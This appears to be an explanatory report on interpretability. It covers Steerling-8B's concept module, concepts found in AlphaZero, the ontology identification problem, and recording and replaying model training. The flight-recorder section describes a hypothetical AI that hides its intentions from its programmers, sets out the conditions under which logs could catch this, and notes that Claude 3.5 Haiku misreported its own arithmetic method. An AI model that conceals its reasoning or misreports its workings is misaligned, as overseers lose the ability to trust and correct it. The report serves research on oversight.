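People can sometimes name an unnamed concept after training by looking at the words it makes more likely. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* uses this method and presents a sample of 50 such concepts. This is post-hoc interpretation, so a label can be plausible but wrong, just as it can for an ordinary neuron. Naming all the unnamed concepts would also take a lot of work, because there are three of them for every named one.

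The residual matters more than its share suggests. The team trained a model of about 1.5 billion weights without a residual, and its predictions were clearly worse from the start. It scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense on which guessing scores 25%, compared with 36% with the residual. The team therefore kept the residual. However, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. These results are compatible because a model may need the residual while it is learning but depend on it much less later, especially if training keeps deleting parts of it.

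### What happens before the module

The 32 layers before Steerling-8B's concept module are no easier to read than those of an ordinary model. In the invented example, the split shows that the tennis concept favoured "umpire", but it doesn't show how the model worked out that the player was shouting at an official. Similarly, an engineer can read the final sum in X's ranking system but not the network that supplies the probabilities. If Steerling-8B added 36 and 59, the split might attribute "95" to a concept such as arithmetic, but it wouldn't show how the earlier layers did the addition.

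Madsen and colleagues promise answers to particular questions about an output and don't claim that people can understand every neuron. Guide Labs' summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), likewise calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

The model comes with two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each word of the prompt mattered by adding up gradients along a path from a blank to the word. A blank is a suitable starting point because the model saw blanks constantly in training, but the points in between are mixtures of blank and word that never occurred in training.

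The other explanation comes from searching the training data for passages that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues stress that this shows the passages are similar to the output, not that they caused it. A programmer could use this search to find where a false claim might have come from, but would have to retrain the model without the passage to be sure.

### Changing what the model writes

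If a concept represents what its name describes, strengthening it should make the model write about that subject. The team tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding each concept's numbers to the activations in several of the model's layers. A judge model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. For comparison, they also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

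| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Strengthened concept, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Strengthened concept, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, the method worked poorly for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers concluded that the model had never encountered this kind of intervention in training, so they trained it to respond. After that, strengthening a concept expressed it more clearly than prompting did, but the text read less well, and the two methods were about equally good overall.

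The exact split shows how much a word's score changes if someone edits a concept inside the module. It doesn't predict these results, because a change in earlier layers first passes through the rest of the network, and every new word then influences the words that follow.

### Does readability cost more in larger models?

To measure what the module costs, the team trained four families of models: left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without it. The smallest had about 10 million weights before the module was added, and the largest had several billion. For each family, the researchers found the lowest loss that a given amount of computation could buy and fitted a curve to the results. From their fits, we can work out how much the loss falls with ten times the computation:

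| Type of model | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

As the models got larger, the loss fell faster with the module than without it. It would have fallen more slowly if readability impaired larger models more. Madsen and colleagues explain that every model carries the same concept library, which accounts for about 89% of the weights in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The module therefore raises the loss by an unusually large amount in the smallest models, and the gap seems to close as models grow. The team concludes that the module imposes a small, fixed penalty for each type of model rather than one that grows with size.

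The experiment is evidence against a growing penalty, but it does not establish that the penalty is constant. In its summary, the company describes the curves as having the same slope, but the fits do not support this. Madsen and colleagues also describe the range of computation as three orders of magnitude, but the runs they list for the four families used from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, and the team did not train a model of that size without the module for comparison.

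An extrapolation from the small models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 15 words instead of 14. This fairly good forecast shows that builders can predict how a readable model will perform, but it doesn't measure how much better an ordinary model would have done.

### Readability measures at scale

The researchers also tracked four measures of readability, and all of them improved with computation in both types of model:

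| Measure | Better when | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting named concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Share of the score from all concepts | Higher | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| Match between a concept and its name, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

The error of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well. Atlas assigns only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a passage, so a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also have an error of about 0.002. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts in new text, which is better evidence.

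Training directly rewards the first two measures and indirectly rewards the third, so larger models' better scores on them are not very surprising. The fourth is more informative because the main training run did not reward it. The judge, again the Mistral model that had named the concepts, rated how well each concept's name matched the words it most strongly promotes. A rating of 3 means a partial match and 4 a good match with some noise, so a typical concept in Steerling-8B matches its name fairly well.

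### Comparison with opaque models

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics:

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 |
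| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 |

The other six models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the 10% the team reports. The most relevant comparison is with LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and scored ten points higher with about twice the computation. The gap widened after the team trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6 on six tests, 26% below the 45.4 average of five comparable models.

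Some of the gap comes from mistakes in the main training run that had nothing to do with concepts. The team gradually raised the typical share of blanks in the training text from 20% to 80%, which left the model with too little context, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained too little mathematics and code. Training on the last 150 billion tokens repaired much of the damage, raising the score on school mathematics problems from 14% to 44%. An otherwise identical model without the module would show how much of the gap is due to readability.

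### Beyond 8 billion weights

The module's direct overhead will probably stay small, since with a fixed library its share of the weights would fall below 1% in the largest models. But a more capable model would probably use many ideas that are missing from the library's 33,732 concepts, which come mostly from the topics of existing documents. Madsen and colleagues hope to expand the library to millions of concepts, which would make the module larger again.

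It is also unclear how far readability would keep improving. The team fitted two kinds of curve to the share of the score that comes from concepts. One eventually approaches 100%, and the other levels off at about 86%, which Steerling-8B has already passed. The results from the small models aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

Later training could also undo some of the gains. During the last third of the main run, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply, a rise the team had not seen in its small experiments. Further training reduced the overlap to 1.55, but teaching the model to follow instructions raised it to 2.86. The team stopped training there, so it has not tested whether the concepts would keep their meanings if further training rewarded the model for completing long tasks.

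## AlphaZero and chess knowledge without human names

Steerling-8B has unnamed concepts as well as named ones because its library doesn't cover everything useful for predicting text. A system limited to concepts people already have would have to do without the rest. Chess is a good place to study that loss, because players have been naming ideas about the game for centuries and ratings measure playing strength.

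DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. A search procedure uses the network to explore possible moves and replies, and produces better move probabilities. Training then adjusts the network to predict those improved probabilities and the results of the games.

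Deep Blue and its successors relied largely on chess knowledge that programmers had written in, and they could beat world champions. So a system limited to human concepts can play better than any human. But AlphaZero reliably beat these older programs, and its lead over them roughly indicates how much playing strength a system would lose under that limit. The estimate is rough because AlphaZero also searches differently.

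### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts to find out whether it had arrived at them on its own. They wrote 116 concepts as short programs and took others from the formula that the chess program Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions. One simple concept has the value 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise.

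For each concept, the researchers fitted linear probes to the activations of every layer at many points in training. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. If a probe does well on new positions, the layer contains the concept in an easily readable form. Probes on the raw position and on the untrained network usually did poorly, so training must have made the concepts easier to read.

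Most concepts became more readable over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers, after which their scores levelled off. One exception was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, which became more readable through all the layers, presumably because it requires looking ahead.

The full training run took a million steps, but AlphaZero learned the basics early:

| Training steps | What changed |
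|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to influence its evaluation of positions |
| 10,000–30,000 | It learned most of the importance of material |
| About 32,000 | Many concepts became much more readable, and king safety and mobility began to matter much more |
| 25,000–60,000 | It adopted the standard opening moves |
| 128,000 | The relative values it gave the pieces were close to those in chess books |

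Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had a crude grasp of material and the version at 32,000 had a solid one. The later version won all 100 of their games. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His agreement with the probes is good evidence that they picked up something real about how AlphaZero plays.

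A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to split the activations into patterns, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Some human concepts became harder to read from the network as AlphaZero got stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, became easier to read at first and then harder again.

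*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline with depth in a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre were detectable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in deeper ones.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

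Several of the same researchers then looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that the human concepts did not cover. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task. It represents each concept as a direction in the network's activations, written as a list *v* with one number for each activation.

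They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it considered clearly worse. They then looked for the list *v* with the smallest total Σ|*v*ᵢ| such that

*v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ

at every step *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and the worse line. A small total favours lists that are mostly zeros. (The left side has to exceed the right by some minimum amount in practice, since a list of nothing but zeros would otherwise win.)

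Suppose a layer has three activations. At one step they are (2, 1, 0) in the preferred line and (0, 1, 0) in the worse one, and at the next step they are (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). If the required gap is 1, the best list is (0.5, 0, 0). This makes both gaps 1, and the candidate concept is whatever the first activation represents. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

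The team searched the last layer of the network's main part and a layer that helps choose the move. In both, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games, with 8,269 against 7,857 in the main part's last layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the layer that helps choose the move. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, though it doesn't show that the extra variation is useful.

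Most candidates were useless, so the researchers kept only the concepts they could teach to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Before training, the earlier checkpoint chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A checkpoint trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

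The second filter was for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each remaining *v* from the main directions of variation in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if the version rebuilt from AlphaZero's games had the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would survive both filters. But a concept that people know but rarely get to use might also pass.

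### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

1. The grandmaster looked for the best continuation in each position.
2. The grandmaster saw the same positions again, with AlphaZero's continuations.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

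An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated or gave them a verbal explanation. The team assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
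| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

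The scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the spread of gains and losses they report implies at least 0.3. The improvement is therefore less certain than they suggest, even before considering its cause.

The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles but were shown strong AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts. The players may therefore have improved because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. The test on the earlier checkpoint included a comparison with random positions, so the evidence that the concepts are teachable is stronger for neural networks than for people.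 Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so it is impossible to tell whether a player improved more because they were a better student or because their concepts were easier.

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and the results support that modest claim. But someone can learn to use a concept without being able to state it. The researchers describe one concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They warn that such labels oversimplify, and a programmer couldn't write a reliable rule from this one.

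### A goal stated in diamonds

The lack of a good label becomes a safety problem when people write goals or checks in their own concepts and the system represents the world in different ones. Someone then has to translate between the two and keep the translation correct as the system learns. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible.

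Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In a hypothetical case, programmers know about atoms but not about what is inside them. Their AI's model of the world is a list of atoms, with carbon atoms labeled 6. The programmers write a goal that counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s.

Now the AI discovers nuclear physics and switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. The world contains as much diamond as before, but nothing in the new model has the label 6, so the count is zero. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this reinterpretation utility rebinding and offers no general formula for it.

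Rebinding can also require a value judgement. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, and the old goal doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon. The answer matters little for diamonds, but a similar question would matter much more for a goal that refers to people. Chimpanzees share many of people's mental abilities, so defining "person" by those abilities would decide, perhaps by accident, how much chimpanzees matter.

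According to Arbital, the problem is likely to arise well before an AI discovers new physics, since the AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Something like this happened in AlphaZero. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material became harder to predict from the network's later layers, even with newly fitted probes. A safety check that read material from one of those layers would have become less accurate, although the rules of chess had not changed.

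An AI that is unsure what its goal refers to could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find "programmers" in its new model. A commenter on the page replies that this problem comes from defining things by hand. A system that had learned from experience what a programmer is could update that concept in the same way. This is a strong objection to the diamond example, since current systems learn their concepts from data. People would still have to check that the updated concept covers what they meant by "programmer".

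### What to do about unfamiliar concepts

Builders could avoid the translation problem by restricting a system to human concepts and accepting weaker performance. Cyc's builders did so when they wrote its ontology by hand. Such a system may be good enough in a narrow field, as Deep Blue was in chess.

The diamond example also shows how a restriction can fail. Suppose the programmers only allow models in which the world is made of simple atoms. When the AI sees evidence of nuclei, its simplest permitted explanation is that a giant computer made of simple atoms is simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds outside this imaginary computer. The AI in this thought experiment has practically unlimited computing power, so we shouldn't expect exactly this behaviour in practice. Leakage in concept bottleneck models is a milder version of the same failure, because the model encodes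 information that has no named concept in the values of concepts that do.

Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers on both AlphaZero studies, prefers to let systems go beyond human concepts and to teach people the new ones. According to 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), she showed in 2018 that popular interpretability methods did not explain how networks work. She later gave up trying to describe whole networks and decided to teach people at least part of the knowledge they contain. She borrowed from educational theory the idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things a student can't yet do alone but can do with a teacher's help.

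New concepts may also need new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words that people and models can share. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model new words that control the length and variety of its responses. But people already understood length and variety, so this was easier than learning an idea that only the machine has.

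Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people can learn from stronger machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues showing that human Go players improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo introduced unconventional strategies. But Go and chess give students quick feedback on exact problems. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, who points out that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be unhappy with a method they could use but not explain to their colleagues.

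The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen has already faced this problem. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) describe an AI system that produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. Krenn and his collaborators could verify them by calculation, but after half a year they still didn't understand why the designs worked.

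Krenn's group had more success with Theseus, a program that represents quantum experiments as graphs and removes unnecessary parts. Physicists can usually understand its solutions immediately and adapt them to other experiments. This meets a standard of understanding that Krenn and Champion take from the philosopher Henk de Regt. By that standard, roughly, people understand a theory if they can see what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The grandmasters met it in part, since they found some of AlphaZero's moves in new positions without using its search.

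For harder cases, Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain discoveries, answer questions and set exercises. They argue that people learn from each other by talking, not by examining each other's neurons. This could work well in physics, where an explanation only has to be true of the detector, but it is riskier for a programmer, who needs an explanation that is true of the AI. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described a valid method of addition, but not the one it had used.

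Krenn rejects the remaining option, which is to use some knowledge without understanding it. According to Newsroom America, he expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He finds this unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles, and he calls it the "dystopia of future science". But he thinks other tools, perhaps AI itself, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

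The argument for accepting knowledge that people can't understand is that insisting on human understanding may eventually do more harm than good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) draws a lesson from chess, where people once improved the play of the programs they worked with. As programs get stronger, human help may stop improving their play or even make it worse. Similarly, requiring a person to approve every step an AI takes in a laboratory could slow research without making it more reliable.

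This option is most reasonable where people can check a result without understanding it, as with a detector design. It is much weaker for an AI's goals, because no separate calculation can confirm that an unfamiliar concept matches what the programmers meant.

Top chess players already rely on knowledge they couldn't have worked out themselves. *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules* (Jacobs) reports that masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that chess programs have checked. Some opponents now deliberately choose slightly worse moves to get them out of those lines. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, grandmaster Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that programs had long rated as flawed and beat an opponent who then had to think for himself.

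## Recording what happens inside a model during training

McGrath and colleagues could tell when AlphaZero learned about king safety because they had checkpoints, or saved copies of its weights, from many points in training. Even when a finished model is hard to understand, its checkpoints may show what changed and when.

### The flight recorder

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) proposes a way to keep the complete history. Yudkowsky worried that an AI whose goals had gone wrong might realise that its programmers would want to correct them, and so pretend to be friendly and disguise the thoughts that would give it away. Unless somebody was watching when it decided to do this, it would look normal from then on.

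His remedy, the flight recorder, stores enough information to recompute the AI's thoughts, rather than the thoughts themselves. Similarly, the record of a chess game lists only the moves, but anyone can replay them to recover any position. For an AI, the hardware has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same results. The recorder also has to log every outside input with its exact timing, including the programmers' changes to the code. Investigators can then start from the beginning and reconstruct the AI's state at any moment.

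Programmers could use the recorder to confirm that the AI received no inputs except those in the log. Yudkowsky thought its more important use was finding thoughts that the AI had only briefly. The thought "I shall now obscure my intentions" might exist only for an instant, but a recording would give people unlimited time to find it. Someone could search ten years later with much better tools, so the AI would have to defeat every tool people ever build to keep the thought hidden.

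Verifying the AI's whole history takes as much computation as the AI has ever used. Snapshots reduce the computation needed to examine a single moment, because investigators can start from the last snapshot before it. If a project saves one every week, they never have to repeat more than a week of computation. The project also needs storage that nobody can overwrite, and analysis tools that the AI has had no chance to influence. Yudkowsky expected only very well-funded projects to manage this, and wrote that "if you have to ask how much it costs, you can't afford it". He also thought a recorder would reduce anxiety far more than it reduced risk.

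His cheaper version is a log of thoughts. The AI, while it is still cooperative, helps its programmers build a subsystem that summarises its thoughts in readable form and writes them to a record it can't alter. This "poor man's flight recorder" works only under three conditions:

1. The desire to hide something is visible at the level of detail that the log records.
2. A person with trusted tools can recognise it for what it is.
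3. The log captures it before the AI can plan and carry out the hiding.

The closest thing today to a readable record of a language model's thinking is its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. But a model spends most of its training learning to predict existing documents, and it writes no such text during that stage, so the only thoughts to record are the numbers it computes.

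### Twenty exabytes

Consider a language model with 80 layers and 70 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens, roughly like Meta's Llama 3 70B. For each token, every layer passes on a list of 8,192 activations. At 2 bytes per number, saving one list per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. For the whole training run, that comes to about 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes. It is also a minimal log, since it leaves out the individual neurons and everything the attention layers compute along the way.

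At 2 bytes per weight, a checkpoint of the same model takes 140 gigabytes, as much as the activations for about 107,000 tokens, the length of a novel. To resume training exactly, the builders also need the optimizer's state, which is usually two running averages of past gradients for every weight. Storing these averages at 4 bytes each brings the checkpoint to 700 gigabytes.

| What the builders save | Size |
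|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 140 gigabytes |
| One checkpoint with the optimizer's state | 700 gigabytes |
| 1,000 checkpoints with the optimizer's state | 700 terabytes |
| One list of activations per layer for every training token | About 20 million terabytes |

If disks cost $15 a terabyte, the disks for the 1,000 checkpoints would cost about $10,000 and those for the activations about $300 million. Builders can therefore afford many checkpoints but not a full log. To see what happened between two checkpoints, they would have to replay that part of the training.

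### Exact replay on current hardware

Rounding makes ordinary training on text difficult to replay. Otherwise, this training seems ideal for replay, because its only inputs are the code, the data in a known order, and the seed that determines the random numbers.

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the order of operations can change a result. In single precision, a common number format, (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ gives 0, because the small number is lost when the computer rounds the first sum. Computing 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ from left to right gives the correct 10⁻⁶. An AI chip splits a long sum among many processors and, for speed, adds their results in whatever order they finish. The rounding varies from run to run because that order does.

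The differences are tiny at first, but they grow because each training step builds on the one before. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), these differences alone make two runs with the same settings produce meaningfully different models. An approximate replay might therefore not contain the event investigators are looking for.

Engineers can make the sums repeatable by fixing their order, which forces some processors to wait. Qiang and colleagues report that this slows one widely used program by up to 37.9% when it computes the gradients for attention. Their better scheduling makes the repeatable version up to 1.28 times faster. If both figures applied to the same case, the program would run at about 79% of its normal speed. Qiang and colleagues say that other parts of training slow down little. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company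 DeepSeek, describes a large model with fully repeatable training at "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek did this mainly for practical reasons such as debugging, so builders may get much of a flight recorder as a by-product of ordinary engineering.

Replay is harder when the model learns from text it generates itself, as in reinforcement learning, because the generation must be repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for making generation repeatable reduced its speed by about 61.5%, and a later one by about 34%. Engineers have since extended the later method to whole reinforcement-learning runs. If the model also searches the web or runs programs during training, a recorder has to log every result the model receives.

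All of this guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, which investigators may not have years later, as Yudkowsky foresaw. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, rewrote the basic operations so that processors from different manufacturers give bit-for-bit identical results. Every chip adds numbers in the same order, rounds at the same points and treats extremely small numbers as zero. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training text doesn't depend on how many chips are in use. On six machines, training this way cost roughly five times as much as with PyTorch, the usual software.

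Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 of the 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step and check it against the published run, which could reveal undisclosed data or a deliberately inserted backdoor. This is the first of Yudkowsky's two uses, and the drawback he identified still applies. The run took 48 chips about 28 days, so a single chip of the same type would need about 3.7 years to repeat it. Replaying the 100 steps between two checkpoints would take that chip about 37 hours. Gensyn's solution is for many volunteers to verify a few steps each.

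### Two abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

With replay, investigators can recover any activation, but they still have to know which ones to examine. Two discoveries from 2022 and 2023 show how hard that can be.

The loss curves of language models have a small bump early in training, around which the models suddenly get much better at using what came earlier in a text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, traced this change to a circuit made of two attention heads. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later says "Ada" again. The previous-token head, in an early layer, has marked "Lovelace" as a word that follows "Ada". At the second "Ada", the induction head, in a later layer, uses that mark to find "Lovelace" and predicts it.

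The second discovery was about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that it represents numbers as angles on a circle.

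An ordinary clock face shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, or 2 o'clock. The network gives every possible answer *c* a score of the form

Σ cos(*k*(θ₉ + θ₅ − θ꜀)),

where θ is a number's angle and each *k* is a speed at which the network goes round the circle. With *k* = 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 and its neighbour, 3, scores 0.87. Adding *k* = 5 raises the score of 2 to 2 and lowers that of 3 to 0. No wrong answer now scores more than 1. The real network used five speeds.

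Once Nanda and colleagues knew which speeds the finished network used, they went back to its checkpoints to measure how much it had relied on the circuit during training. They deleted the parts of the output that depended on those speeds and recorded how much the loss on the training examples rose. The network began relying on the circuit after about 1,400 passes through the training data, and this reliance grew steadily for thousands more passes while the network still failed on new examples. Its performance on new examples improved suddenly only near the end, when training removed the memorised answers.

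So the change looked sudden only to someone watching the loss on new examples. A programmer with the right measure could have seen the circuit forming long before. But the researchers found that measure by analyzing the finished network, so nobody could have used it during the original run.

### From hindsight to forecast

Once people have identified a circuit, they can watch for it in later training runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability to continue a repeated passage appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm that went off when an attention head began to attend strongly to the previous token gave a median warning of 975 steps. An alarm based on the training loss was equally good at ranking the runs from earliest to latest, but it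 gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then set a trap for the method with a second language, in which looking at the previous symbol is useful in its own right. The previous-token head therefore forms even in models that can't learn to copy repeated passages. For each language, Howe ran ten trainings with copying blocked, so that every alarm would be false:

| What sets off the alarm | False alarms, first language | False alarms, trap language |
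|---|---|---|
| The previous-token head | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The head together with early signs of copying | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The combined alarm also gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the trap language. It worked because it covered more of the mechanism, which Howe knew from earlier research.

The length of the warning depends on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, made the gap between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long. Howe found that the alarm usually comes about 84% of the way to the step at which the ability appears. An alarm at step 5,000 would predict the ability at about step 5,930. This rule gave correct ranges for all five runs in a test with new settings. The models were small, and the method applies only to abilities whose mechanism someone has already worked out.

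The timing also varies by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten runs at each of several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns they require. So builders can't rely on the timing of a previous run to decide when to look inside the model.

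Checkpoints that are too far apart add to the uncertainty. Yudkowsky had warned that weekly snapshots could miss the crucial moment. In OLMo-2, another open model, Howe found the previous-token head at 1 billion tokens, when the model still couldn't copy. The model could copy by the next public checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens.

### Following features through training

Researchers know of no circuit to watch for in most of what a model learns. A more general approach is to extract features from many checkpoints and follow them through training. Fitting a separate sparse autoencoder to each checkpoint works badly because matching features across autoencoders is error-prone. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) therefore fits one dictionary of features to all checkpoints at once.

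Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, had introduced this use of such a shared dictionary, called a crosscoder. For a given token, let *a*ₜ be the activations at checkpoint *t*. The crosscoder computes one list of features from all checkpoints together and then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from it:

*f* = σ(Σ *E*ₜ*a*ₜ + *b*),  *â*ₜ = *D*ₜ*f* + *c*ₜ.

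The matrices *E*ₜ and *D*ₜ and the offsets *b* and *c*ₜ are learned, and σ sets weak activations to zero. Each feature has a column in *D*ₜ, and the column's length shows how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*. If the length is near 0 at step 500, 0.2 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 5,000, the feature formed between steps 500 and 5,000.

Ge and colleagues applied this to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with up to 98,304 features. Most features started to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually, and usually lasted for most of the remaining checkpoints. More complex features tended to form later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

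The loss fell fastest before most of these features existed, when the models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. A large change in the loss may therefore involve few new features, and many features can form while the loss changes slowly.

Ge and colleagues also linked features to behaviour. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to connect the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the behaviour. Three different features were each the most important at some point in training, so the mechanism kept changing while the model went on doing the same task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore warns that an explanation may hold at one checkpoint and fail at another.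 An auditor who had explained the behaviour halfway through training would have to check the explanation again at the end.

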